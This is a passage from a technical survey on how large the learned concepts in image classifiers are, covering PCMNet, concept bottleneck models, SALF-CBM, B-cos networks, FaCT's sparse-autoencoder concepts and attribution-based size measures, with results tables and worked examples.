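The training objective keeps a part's vector close to the same learned prototype in every image and keeps the prototypes of different parts apart. It also includes losses from PDiscoNet, an earlier method for finding object parts without part labels. One of these losses favours compact, connected regions, which suits a headlight but may work against a concept such as rust, which can appear in scattered spots.

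PCMNet then clusters the vectors of each part within each class and uses the clusters as concepts, such as round and rectangular versions of a headlight. On a dataset of 196 car models, eight parts gave 3,092 concepts, or about two per part in each class. All the concepts of a part share that part's mask in a given image, so the 3,092 concepts use only eight learned regions per image.

The parts also compete for positions, as the prototypes do in PIP-Net. A position can belong partly to "headlight" and partly to "front of the car", but it can't belong fully to both. Concepts in the remaining area, such as the webbed feet of an albatross, don't get learned masks. For these, Alehdaghi and colleagues went back to displaying patches.

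The version of the paper for the AAAI-26 conference compares PCMNet with both patch-based networks on the car models and on the 200 bird species. All numbers are percentages or percentage points:

| | ProtoPNet | PIP-Net | PCMNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, cars | 84.5 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| Accuracy, birds | 81.4 | 82.0 | 85.1 |
| Stability, cars | 69.6 | 60.8 | 71.5 |
| Stability, birds | 63.6 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
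| Accuracy lost without the top concept, cars | 9.3 | 9.4 | 59.3 |
| Accuracy lost without the top five concepts, cars | 80.1 | 93.2 | 91.7 |

PCMNet is the most accurate of the three, but the type of network also affects accuracy. In the 2025 preprint, PIP-Net reached 88.5% on cars and 85.0% on birds with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, instead of ResNet-50. On birds, this change raised PIP-Net's accuracy almost to PCMNet's level.

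The stability scores are the evidence most relevant to the claim about large regions. Alehdaghi and colleagues computed concept scores on ten subsets of the data, matched the concepts across subsets and measured how similar they were. PCMNet scored highest on both datasets, but on cars it was only 1.9 points ahead of ProtoPNet, which uses fixed positions. The scores also combine concepts of all sizes, so they can't show whether the large ones caused the instability.

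The paper measures faithfulness by how much accuracy a model loses when concepts are deleted, with a larger loss indicating greater faithfulness. On cars, removing the most important concept lowered PCMNet's accuracy by 59.3 points and PIP-Net's by 9.4. After five concepts were removed, however, PIP-Net had lost slightly more accuracy than PCMNet. PCMNet's result also depends heavily on the number of parts. The preprint reports a loss of 80.0 points with four parts and 55.1 with nine, and explains that a model with fewer parts bases its decision on fewer concepts.

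The paper also tested PCMNet's components separately, which gives a better idea of what the flexible regions contributed. The PDiscoNet baseline already has regions of variable size, but it lacks the new training loss and the clustering into concepts. Removing three concepts from each model gave these results on cars:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost without the top three concepts (points) |
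|---|---|---|
| PDiscoNet baseline | 81.2 | 5.4 |
| Baseline with the new loss | 87.8 | 9.2 |
| Baseline with concept clustering | 85.8 | 58.6 |
| Full PCMNet | 90.2 | 67.4 |
| PIP-Net | 86.4 | 62.7 |
| ProtoPNet | 84.5 | 38.6 |

The baseline did worse than both patch-based networks on both measures, so flexible regions alone did not produce the advantage. Clustering accounts for most of the gain in the deletion test, and the new loss accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. Clustering and the new loss may work better with flexible regions than with patches, but showing this would require adding them to a network with fixed patches.

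Alehdaghi and colleagues covered 10%, 20% or 30% of each image with a rectangle centred on the model's most active concept. They report a 7.2% advantage in accuracy for PCMNet at 30%. This result is also hard to interpret because the rectangle's centre depended on the network. It came from a patch in ProtoPNet and PIP-Net and from a mask in PCMNet, so the rectangles could hide different things. For example, the centre of a large mask may lie on a plain car door while the best patch lies on the badge.

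### Concept bottlenecks on equal patches

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts and uses these predictions to choose the class. Many recent versions get the concept scores from CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. CLIP's training gives matching images and captions similar vectors, so the similarity between the vectors for an image and the phrase "black tail" can serve as a concept score.

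These scores usually describe the whole image. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, warned that such a model may recognise an elephant and then report tusks and wrinkled skin that aren't visible. Their model therefore works at two levels. The high level compares the whole image with broad concepts, which are the class names. The low level cuts the image into equal, non-overlapping patches, treats each as a separate image and compares it with more detailed concepts. For each class, it keeps the highest score from any patch.

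The main experiments used 16 patches. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each patch would measure 56 by 56 pixels and cover 6.25% of the image. The features of an isolated patch depend only on the pixels inside it, unlike those of a grid position in ProtoPNet. The similarity scores for "black tail" and "spotted breast" must both come from squares of this size.

Cutting up the image removes a lot of useful information. Panousis and colleagues tested classifiers that used CLIP's image vectors directly, without named concepts:

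| Dataset | Accuracy with whole images | Accuracy with patches |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 81.9% | 47.8% |
| Scenes (717 types) | 65.8% | 46.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 79.4% | 62.9% |

This is better evidence that small patches lack context than the comparison with PCMNet is, because the image encoder stays the same. But some of the drop may occur because CLIP was trained on whole images with captions, so a fragment of a bird is an unusual input.

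The model links the two levels to bring context back. Each high-level concept allows only certain low-level ones, so an image that looks like an Arctic fox can activate the attributes of Arctic foxes. With 16 patches, the link raised the low level's accuracy from 59.6% to 73.2% on birds and from 58.2% to 78.5% on ImageNet. The final concept list therefore depends on the whole image as well as the patches.

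Panousis and colleagues then varied the number of patches on the bird dataset. They compared the model's active concepts with human labels using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of concepts on both lists by the number on at least one. If the model and the labels each list 30 concepts and 9 match, the index is 9/51, or 17.6%. The patch sizes below assume a 224-pixel image:

| Patches | Side of a patch | Low-level accuracy | Match with labels for the image | Match with labels for the species |
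|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 pixels | 73.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% |
| 9 | 75 pixels | 72.0% | 16.1% | 27.2% |
| 16 | 56 pixels | 73.2% | 17.6% | 32.5% |
| 64 | 28 pixels | 73.4% | 18.0% | 31.5% |
| 256 | 14 pixels | 73.4% | 16.7% | 27.4% |

The area of a patch shrinks by a factor of 64 from the top row to the bottom, yet accuracy hardly changes. This is probably because the link to the whole image supports the low level at every patch size. A 14-pixel square of a bird photograph is unlikely to contain as much useful information as a quarter of the image.

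The concept lists changed more. Lists from medium-sized patches matched the labels for the species about five points better than lists from the largest or smallest patches, although the differences for individual images were under two points. This is some evidence that patches can be too large or too small. It doesn't show that different concepts need different sizes, because the scores combine all concepts. To show that, one would need to test whether, for example, "eye colour" works best with 64 patches and "wing pattern" with 4.

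Cutting the image into patches also did little on its own. With 16 patches and no link between the levels, the match with the labels for individual birds was 10.4%, compared with 9.5% for a model that used whole images and the same concepts. The linked model reached 17.6%.

### Concept maps on a grid

In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) present SALF-CBM, a model that produces a map for each named concept. To create targets for these maps, they placed a 7 by 7 grid of points on each training image and drew a red circle around one point at a time, leaving the surroundings visible. CLIP tends to focus on what is inside such a circle but still processes the whole image. They measured CLIP's similarity between each circled image and a concept's phrase, which gave 49 scores per concept for each training image.

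All circles had a radius of 32 pixels, so each covers about 3,200 pixels, or 6.4% of a 224×224-pixel image. This is close to the size of a patch in the 16-patch model. The centres of neighbouring circles are about 37 pixels apart, so the circles overlap. The targets for "fur" and "eye" come from circles of equal size, but fur can score highly in many of them.

SALF-CBM then learns to predict these scores from the activations of an existing network. At each grid position, it computes a concept's strength as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector, which produces a map for each concept. A further layer pools each map into a single number and classifies the image from these numbers. For display, Benou and Riklin Raviv enlarge the map to the size of the image. The highlighted region can therefore be large or small, but the receptive field problem remains.

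Adding maps did not reduce accuracy. With a final layer that uses only a few concepts per class, SALF-CBM reached 75.3% on ImageNet, compared with 72.0% for an earlier concept bottleneck without maps and 74.4% for the original network with a similar final layer. On birds, it matched the earlier bottleneck at about 74.3%, while the original network reached 76.0%.

Benou and Riklin Raviv also tested whether the maps cover the right area, using 4,276 ImageNet images in which people had outlined the main object. They split each map into foreground and background and compared it with the outline. The maps labelled 76.9% of pixels correctly, compared with 73.0% for FullGrad, the best of six attribution methods on this measure. FullGrad had a higher mean average precision, 88.4% against 85.3%. The concepts in this test were class names, such as "goose", so the results suggest that fixed circles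 don't prevent a map from covering a whole object, but they don't show whether a map for "beak" would shrink to the beak.

Users can also choose a region of any shape and see which concepts are strongest inside it. In one example, the model had mistaken a traffic light for a parking meter. When the researchers selected the lights, they found that the model had mainly detected concepts related to signs there. They then strengthened the concepts "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region, and the prediction changed to "traffic light". The user sets the size of the region, so a well-fitting outline doesn't show that the network treats the traffic light as one concept.

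Circle size made little difference to accuracy within the range that Benou and Riklin Raviv tried. On ImageNet, increasing the radius from 32 to 37 pixels changed accuracy from 75.32% to 75.31%. On birds, accuracy stayed between 73.4% and 74.4% for all combinations of three grid sizes and radii of 27 and 32 pixels. But the largest of these circles has less than twice the area of the smallest, while the fur and the eye in the earlier example differed by a factor of more than 60. They also chose one radius for each dataset, so all concepts in a dataset had circles of the same size.

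## How large are learned concepts when attribution maps measure them?

Most of the methods above start from a piece of an image whose size a designer has chosen. To find out how large a learned concept is, researchers instead have to count the pixels that activate it. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did this with FaCT, an image classifier that combines a B-cos network with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE supplies the concepts, and the B-cos network makes it possible to divide a concept's activation into pixel contributions.

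### The B-cos transform

A unit in an ordinary network multiplies its inputs $\mathbf{x}$ by weights $\mathbf{w}$ and adds up the products. The result depends on the lengths of the two vectors and on the angle between them:

$$\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x}=\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{w}) .$$

Such a unit can produce a high output just because its weights are large, even if they point in quite a different direction from the input. Böhle (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, proposed a unit that depends more on the angle. It scales the weights to length 1, written $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$, and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine:

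$$\text{B-cos}(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{w})=\hat{\mathbf{w}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x}\;\lvert\cos(\mathbf{x},\hat{\mathbf{w}})\rvert^{B-1} .$$

The designer chooses the number $B$. At $B=1$ the extra factor disappears, and at higher values it reduces the output of weights that are poorly aligned with the input. For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. The weights (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the output with $B=2$ is 5. The weights (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so an ordinary unit would output 3, but the B-cos unit with $B=2$ outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

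The output cannot exceed the length of the input, and it reaches that limit only when the weights and the input point in the same direction. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images of that class.

### Why the whole stack is one linear map

The cosine factor is a single number for each unit, so we can multiply it into the unit's weights instead of its output. For a layer with the weight matrix $\hat{\mathbf{W}}$, this gives

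$$\tilde{\mathbf{W}}(\mathbf{x})=\lvert\cos(\mathbf{x},\hat{\mathbf{W}})\rvert^{B-1}\odot\hat{\mathbf{W}},\qquad \text{output}=\tilde{\mathbf{W}}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{x},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each row of the matrix by that row's own factor. The matrix $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}(\mathbf{x})$ changes from input to input, but for any one input it is a fixed table of numbers. The next layer has a table of its own, and so on up the network. With $\mathbf{a}_l$ as the input to layer $l$, the output of $L$ layers is

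$$f(\mathbf{x})=\tilde{\mathbf{W}}_L(\mathbf{a}_L)\cdots\tilde{\mathbf{W}}_2(\mathbf{a}_2)\,\tilde{\mathbf{W}}_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{W}_{1\to L}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{x} .$$

A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so for this image the whole network amounts to one linear map.

For instance, the two units from the example can form a first layer, followed by a second layer with a single unit whose weights are (1, 0). The first layer's units have effective weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0), and they output 5 and 1.8. The cosine between the second unit's weights and (5, 1.8) is about 0.94, so the second layer outputs 4.70. Multiplying the two layers' effective weights gives about (0.565, 0.753) for the original inputs. The input 3 therefore contributes 1.69 and the input 4 contributes 3.01, which add up to 4.70.

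A pixel's contribution is its value times its effective weight, summed over the colour channels. The attribution map is the list of these contributions, which add up exactly to the output.

Constant terms, or biases, would break this exact sum because they add to the output without coming from any pixel, so B-cos networks leave them out. Ordinary networks that use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, also reduce to one linear map per image once their biases are removed. But *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that the weights of such a map don't generally align with the input. Removing the biases therefore makes the sum exact, and the B-cos transform is meant to make the maps readable.

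Modern networks contain other parts that have to fit the scheme. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, adapted them one by one:

- Normalization layers divide activations by their standard deviation, which is a fixed factor for a given image. The learned constants in these layers had to go, and so did the stored averages that one common type subtracts.
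- Attention computes a weighted sum of patch vectors. Once the image has determined the weights, this is linear too.
- Vision transformers add a position embedding, a vector that encodes where a patch lies, to every patch vector. Part of the output then comes from these embeddings, so the pixel contributions alone are incomplete.

Böhle and colleagues found that the position embeddings didn't make the maps harder to interpret. *FaCT* uses a vision transformer they published, but its derivation has no term for position embeddings. The claim that pixels account for the entire activation therefore holds more strictly for FaCT's convolutional networks than for its transformer.

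How a B-cos network receives colour also affects any measurement of size. A black pixel normally has the values (0, 0, 0), and since a contribution is a value times a weight, black pixels could not contribute. A black dog's fur would be missing from the attribution map. Böhle and colleagues avoid this by giving each pixel six values: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of these. Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and the six values add up to 3 for every colour.

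Contributions that add up correctly could still lie in unhelpful places. To check this, Böhle and colleagues joined images of different classes into 3 by 3 grids and measured how much of each class's positive attribution fell on the correct image. For vision transformers, they used 2 by 2 grids and moved the network across them in steps. The built-in maps did better than other attribution methods on all the architectures they tested. Raising $B$ also improved the placement but lowered accuracy, which fell from 93.8% at $B=1.25$ to 92.4% at $B=2.5$ on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. The test checks location only coarsely, since each correct area is a ninth or a quarter of the grid, so a map could pass it without fitting the outline of a small part such as a beak.

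### Inserting the sparse autoencoder

B-cos maps show which pixels support "school bus" but not which concepts do. To get concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cut a trained B-cos network at some layer $l$ and put an SAE into the gap. An image then passes through FaCT in four steps:

1. The lower layers turn the image into a feature grid $\mathbf{F}$.
2. At each grid position, the SAE's encoder computes a strength for every concept, sets negative strengths to zero and keeps only the $k$ highest. This gives the concept strengths $\mathbf{U}$.
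3. The SAE's decoder rebuilds an approximate feature grid from those strengths.
4. The upper layers compute the class scores from the rebuilt grid alone.

CRAFT factorizes activations that the network has already used, so its concepts play no part in the prediction. In FaCT, all the information that reaches the upper layers has to pass through the concepts, so the classifier loses anything the dictionary fails to capture. FaCT's explanations are therefore exact for the network with the SAE inside it, but only approximate for the original B-cos network.

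For a given image, the decoder and the upper layers together form one linear map from concept strengths to class scores. The score for class $c$, called its logit, is

$$L_c=\sum_{k}\;\sum_{i,j}\tilde{W}^{\,c}_{i,j,k}\,U_{i,j,k},$$

where $U_{i,j,k}$ is the strength of concept $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $\tilde{W}^{\,c}_{i,j,k}$ is its effective weight. The inner sum is the contribution of concept $k$. For example, suppose that "wheel" has a strength of 2 at one position with a weight of 1.5, and that "yellow" has a strength of 1 at two positions with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. "Wheel" then contributes 3.0 and "yellow" contributes 0.8, for a logit of 3.8. In an actual example from the paper, a yellow concept from an early layer contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus".

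The same reasoning works downwards, from a concept to the pixels. The encoder has no biases, and setting a negative strength to zero is the same as multiplying it by 0 (positive strengths are multiplied by 1). Keeping the $k$ highest strengths works the same way. The lower layers and the encoder therefore also form a single linear map for a given image, and the pixel contributions add up to the concept's activation, which is its strength summed over all grid positions:

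$$\sum_{i,j}U_{i,j,k}=\sum_{\text{pixels}}\text{contribution to concept }k .$$

With SAEs at two layers, the method can also measure how much a concept in the earlier layer contributes to one in the later layer. For example, a "curve" concept in an early layer accounts for 2.9% of the activation of a "wheel" concept in a late one.

An attribution map for a concept can show the pixels behind either its activation or its contribution to a particular class. The activation map counts every grid position equally, while the contribution map gives more weight to positions on which the class depends. If the network detects fur on a dog and on a rug but uses only the dog's fur to recognise a terrier, the two maps should differ. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues derived both, saw no distinguishable difference between them in their experiments, and used the activation map throughout.

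The researchers tested FaCT's contributions by deleting concepts from most to least important, using 8 images from each of 50 classes. Logits and accuracy dropped faster when FaCT's contributions set the order than when saliency or Sobol indices did, two approximate measures of importance from earlier work. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the Sobol indices because they need many random deletions per image. With thousands of concepts, the researchers could run only 4 rounds of deletions, compared with 32 in CRAFT, and still needed more than 32,000 passes through the network for each image.

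Accuracy in the deletion test collapsed after only a few deletions in the early layers of both convolutional networks, because a small set of concepts was active in every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activation vector, which an SAE without biases has no other way to represent. When these concepts were protected from deletion, FaCT's contributions still did best.

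### How the concepts were trained

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues started from three B-cos networks already trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 (another convolutional network) and a small vision transformer with a few convolutional layers at the bottom. They kept the networks' weights fixed and trained only the SAEs, one per layer. The final versions had these settings:

| Network | Layer | Concepts in the dictionary | Concepts active per position |
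|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 | Block 2 of 4 | 8,192 | 32 |
| | Block 3 of 4 | 16,384 | 32 |
| | Block 4 of 4 | 16,384 | 16 |
| Vision transformer | Block 4 of 10 | 16,384 | 64 |
| | Block 8 of 10 | 8,192 | 32 |
| | Block 9 of 10 | 16,384 | 32 |
| | Block 10 of 10 | 8,192 | 32 |

The transformer's fourth block needed 64 active concepts because using fewer reduced accuracy too much. The last block of ResNet-50 has 49 grid positions with 16 active concepts at each, so an image can activate at most 784 of the 16,384 concepts.

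Storing every activation vector from over a million images would take too much space, so the researchers drew a sample from each image. They used importance sampling, which chooses positions at random but gives a higher probability to those that contributed more to the predicted class. On a 7 by 7 grid, uniform sampling would pick the position over a dog's eye about 2% of the time. If that position supplied 10% of the contribution, importance sampling would pick it about 10% of the time.

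Importance sampling could influence which sizes of concept the dictionary contains. When every position counts equally, as in ICE, a meadow supplies many more training vectors than an eye does. Importance sampling gives small but decisive patterns a better chance of being learned and reduces the share of large backgrounds that the network ignores. The dictionary is therefore biased towards patterns that matter for classification over others the network represents.

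Inserting the SAE lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% in the networks and layers reported, and added less than 0.2 milliseconds of computing time per image. On the 200 bird species, accuracy fell by less than 1% in a ResNet-34 with smaller dictionaries of 1,024 or 2,048 concepts. So the concepts retain most of the information the classifier needs, at least on these two datasets.

Another run might produce somewhat different concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared dictionaries for DenseNet-121 that were trained with different numbers of active concepts. On a stability scale where 1 would mean identical dictionaries, they scored 0.76 in the second block and 0.70 in the last, so many concepts recur, but not all.

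### Counting the pixels

The formula for spatial size ignores pixels with negative contributions, which reduce a concept's activation. Sort the positive contributions in one image from highest to lowest and call them $a_{(1)}\ge a_{(2)}\ge\dots\ge a_{(n)}$. The size in image $I$ is the smallest number of them that reaches 80% of their total:

$$s_k(I)=\min\Bigl\{m:\ \sum_{r=1}^{m}a_{(r)}\ \ge\ 0.8\sum_{r=1}^{n}a_{(r)}\Bigr\} .$$

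The spatial size of concept $k$ is the average of $s_k(I)$ over images.

In one toy map, six pixels hold shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The first two add up to 0.7 and the first three to 0.8, so the size is 3. In a second map, ten pixels hold 0.1 each, and it takes eight of them to reach 0.8, so the size is 8. If these maps showed the same concept in two images, its spatial size would be the average, 5.5.

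| Toy map | Pixels with positive attribution | Pixels needed for 80% | Fraction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong pixel and five weaker ones | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Ten equal pixels | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The count depends on both the area the attribution covers and how evenly it is spread. It doesn't depend on how strongly the concept is active, since doubling every contribution leaves the shares unchanged. The pixels' positions don't matter either. Eight neighbouring pixels and eight scattered across the image both count as 8, so a single large patch of rust can have the same measured size as dozens of small spots.

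Some familiar areas help to give the numbers a scale. If a concept's attribution were perfectly even, its spatial size in a 224 by 224 image would be:

| Area with even attribution | Pixels in the area | Spatial size |
|---|---|---|
| An eye of 20 × 20 pixels | 400 | 320 |
| One cell of a 7 × 7 grid | 1,024 | 820 |
| One 64-pixel crop | 4,096 | 3,277 |
| Half the image | 25,088 | 20,071 |
| The whole image | 50,176 | 40,141 |

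The largest value the measure can take for an image of this size is therefore 40,141.

The main text of *FaCT* bases the definition on 80% of the "total attribution", while the appendix specifies positive attribution. This matters when a map has negative pixels. Suppose the six-pixel map also contained a pixel with a contribution of −0.2. The net total would be 0.8, and 80% of that is 0.64, which two pixels already reach. The formula above follows the appendix, which is more precise.

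The average also depends on which images are included. The definition averages over the dataset, but for the plots in the main paper, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used only the 5% of test images that activated a concept most strongly, or at least ten images if the concept was active in that many. They left out concepts active in fewer than five images. A concept's activation is a sum over grid positions, so a close-up full of fur will usually score higher than a dog in the distance. If they ranked images by this sum, the plots show concepts in images where they appear large, and their typical size could be smaller.

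### The measured sizes

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that concepts vary widely in spatial size in both early and late layers, and in both convolutional networks and the vision transformer. Their examples include a small "bike helmet" concept from a late layer of DenseNet-121 and a large "wooden texture" concept from an early layer of the transformer. The paper plots the distributions without listing medians or percentiles, so it gives no exact figure for how much larger the large concepts are.

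It would be easy to assume that concepts grow with depth, since receptive fields do. The two examples go the other way, but they come from different architectures as well as different layers, so they can't establish a trend in either direction. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues don't claim one. The other concepts they show suggest that both kinds of layer contain both narrow and broad patterns:

| Network | Earlier layer | Later layer |
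|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Red dots, curves, tiles, green background, small animal legs | Baby faces, shoreline, red surfaces, arches, ping-pong balls |
| Vision transformer (blocks 9 and 10) | Dog faces, lenses, sharp dark ears, a junco's beak, bright yellow | Branches, human hands, car wheels, bathroom tiles, a Saint Bernard's fur |

The kind of pattern does seem to change with depth. The earlier DenseNet layer had more colours and simple shapes, and the later one had more objects and scenes. On the bird dataset, the third block of ResNet-34 likewise had many concepts for heads, beaks, legs and tails, while the second had curves, yellow plumage and backgrounds such as branches or water. The researchers picked these examples and named them by eye, so they illustrate the range of concepts but not how common each kind is.

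The plots count each concept once, however much it contributes to predictions. A rarely used concept for ping-pong balls has the same weight as a concept that is active in every image. The plots therefore show the spread of sizes across the whole dictionary. A typical explanation uses only the concepts active in one image, so its spread could be narrower or wider.

A wide spread in measured sizes is a problem for any method that illustrates all concepts with squares of the same size, even if the exact figures are unknown. This conclusion assumes that a large attribution map means a large concept, which may not be true.

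### Size is separate from sharing

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also measured how widely classes share a concept. They took the share $p_k(l)$ of a concept's total activation that comes from images of class $l$ and computed the entropy

$$H_k=-\sum_{l}p_k(l)\log p_k(l) .$$

A concept that is active in only one class has an entropy of 0. The entropy is 0.69 if the concept is split evenly between two classes, and about 6.9 if it is spread evenly over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In DenseNet-121, an earlier layer had a larger proportion of widely shared concepts than a later one. In both DenseNet-121 and the transformer, even the later layers contained a mixture of widely shared and class-specific concepts.

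None of this involves area. Small concepts can be specific, like "fox head", or general, like "animal eyes", and the large "fur" concept was widely shared. The paper reports no correlation between size and entropy.

CRAFT learns a separate set of concepts for each class, so when a model mistakes a basketball picture for volleyball, CRAFT may list a "floor" concept under each class without connecting the two. FaCT can show that both classes draw on the same "ball" and "jersey" concepts. This advantage comes from sharing one dictionary across classes, which a method could do while still learning from crops of a single size, so it is not evidence against fixed sizes.

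### Limits that the researchers state

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that an exact explanation may not be understandable. Participants in their user study gave some concepts low ratings, and it is unknown whether a network without such concepts could classify equally well. The researchers suggest training the network and the SAE together, favoring interpretable concepts, instead of adding the SAE afterwards.

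They also note the ongoing debate over whether SAEs find the right concepts, and expect FaCT to benefit from better SAEs. A different dictionary could divide the same activations differently and so change the measured sizes. For example, one that merged "dog's eye" and "dog's snout" into "dog's face" would yield fewer small concepts for the same network. The stated limitations don't cover the size measure itself.

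### Spatial extent in other models

Three other studies from 2025 and 2026 examined which image regions SAE concepts depend on, all in vision transformers without B-cos layers. They measured related properties, but none counted pixels as *FaCT* does.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, compared the patches where a concept is active with the patches that cause the activation. They trained SAEs on each layer of CLIP's image encoder and traced concepts back to the image with an approximate attribution method. A concept they called "despair" was most active on a patch of empty floor, but the method traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

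In a test of the maps, patches were restored to a blank image one at a time, starting with those the attribution ranked highest. The concept's activation recovered faster than when the patches where it had been most active were restored first. Choosing patches by attribution helped slightly even for concepts that were active in the expected place. This supports measuring size from attribution maps, because a map of where a concept is active can miss the evidence for it entirely.

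Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 concepts of each layer by hand and marked those whose activation and evidence lay in different places. They found few before layer 9, and the share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. The two locations roughly agreed for most of the concepts inspected, though 100 concepts per layer is a small sample and the researchers call this judgement subjective.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same mismatch in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The researchers extracted 32,000 concepts from the model. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, one of the three most important concepts was active almost everywhere except on the animal. This concept disappeared when the researchers removed the animal, so it wasn't a background detector. The "elsewhere" concept would cover most of the picture if measured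 by where it is active, although the evidence for it lies in the animal.

The same study measured each concept's footprint, meaning how its activation is distributed over the positions of the grid across 1.4 million images. Most concepts had high entropy, so they could appear almost anywhere, while a smaller group appeared mostly in certain positions, such as the left or the bottom of the image. Because this entropy combines positions from many images, it can rank concepts by size in the wrong order. On a 16 by 16 grid, an "eye" concept that occupies one random position per image covers all 256 positions equally over many images, for an entropy of 5.5. A concept that always fills the entire left half covers only 128 positions and has an entropy of 4.9, despite being 128 times as large in any single image.

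Fel and colleagues also found hundreds of concepts that were active only in registers, extra vectors that DINOv2 stores alongside the patches. These concepts responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting or motion blur. Registers have no position on the patch grid, so the size of these concepts can't be read from an activation map.

*Beyond Semantics* (2026), the most recent of the three studies, measured how much a concept depends on its surroundings. Ro, Choi and Kim took two crops of the same image, shifted by one patch so that most patches appeared in both with identical pixels, and compared where a concept was active within the shared area. Their score is the distance the activation has to move to turn one map into the other, divided by the diagonal of the shared grid and averaged over five images.

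In the smallest of their CLIP models, for example, the shared grid would measure 13 by 13 patches for a standard input, with a diagonal of about 18.4. If a concept's activation sits on a single patch and jumps three patches across and four down, it moves a distance of 5, for a score of 0.27. An activation that stays on the same content scores 0. Ro and colleagues called concepts with low scores local and those with high scores global, with the boundary set separately for each model:

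| CLIP model | Concepts | Boundary | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 24,576 | 0.14 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| L/14 | 32,768 | 0.20 | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| L/14 with larger images | 32,768 | 0.13 | 68.1% | 31.9% |

The exact shares depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries, but the distributions had a large peak at low scores and further peaks at high ones. Three other families of vision transformer also had a large low-scoring group and a separate high-scoring one.

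The local and global concepts carried different information. In the B/16 model, removing the local concepts reduced the score for labelling regions of a scene from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the global ones left it at 26.0. The local group contains more than twice as many concepts, which may explain part of the difference.

A concept that this study calls "local" can still be large. Fur that covers half the image and stays on the dog in both crops would get a low score, although its spatial size could be around 20,000 pixels. Large vision transformers also tend to use a few patches, often in plain background, to store information about the whole image, and the locations of these patches change when the crop shifts. In the B/16 model, the global concepts had an average activation of 83 on such patches and 1.7 on all others, so their high scores may largely reflect where the network stores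 global information rather than broad evidence.

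## Does a large attribution map prove that the concept is large?

A concept's attribution map can be large for two reasons. The network may detect a small pattern in many places, as it could with fur if any tuft is enough to activate the concept. Or it may detect a single pattern that requires a large area, as it could with a shoreline if the concept activates only when there is water on one side and sand on the other. The concept itself is large only in the second case.

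### Many detections or one

Spatial size can't separate these two cases. FaCT's sparse autoencoder processes each grid position on its own, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues add up a concept's strength over all positions before they trace it to the pixels. If $A_{i,j}(p)$ is the contribution of pixel $p$ to the concept's strength at position $(i,j)$, the finished map shows

$$A(p)=\sum_{i,j}A_{i,j}(p) .$$

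Summing removes the information about which position each pixel contributed to. Suppose ten positions each detect a tuft of fur, and each receives a contribution of 1 from a different pixel. The map then has ten pixels with a value of 1, and the spatial size is 8. If a single position detects a shoreline and receives a contribution of 1 from each of those ten pixels, the map and the spatial size are the same.

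The number of active positions and the width of the evidence behind each one can also vary independently, and three of the four combinations produce a wide map:

| | Narrow evidence per position | Wide evidence per position |
|---|---|---|
| One active position | Small map (an eye) | Wide map (a shoreline) |
| Many active positions | Wide map (fur) | Wide map (an "elsewhere" concept) |

The last cell describes the concepts that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2. These concepts are active all over the background, but only if a certain animal is in the picture.

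Even the shoreline is an uncertain example of a large concept. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues gave this name to a concept in a late layer of DenseNet-121 and cited it to show that concepts need not be objects or parts. But we can't tell from the name whether the network detects the shoreline as a whole or separately detects the many small places where foam meets sand.

FaCT does not currently report a separate attribution map for each grid position, but researchers could compute these maps because its exact sums also hold for each position. If the maps are narrow for "fur" and wide for "shoreline", that would be good evidence that only "shoreline" is a large concept.

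### How much small patches can decide

A classifier that can only use small patches should do badly if networks recognise images mainly by large arrangements of parts. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such a classifier, BagNet, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They replaced many of the 3 by 3 windows in ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 windows, which limits the receptive field of each final position to a small square. BagNet computes a score for every class from each square and averages these scores over the image, ignoring how the squares are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would count as more evidence for "bike" in such a model than a photograph of a bicycle.

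Its top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores, was still high:

| Side of the patch | Share of a 224 × 224 image | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% |

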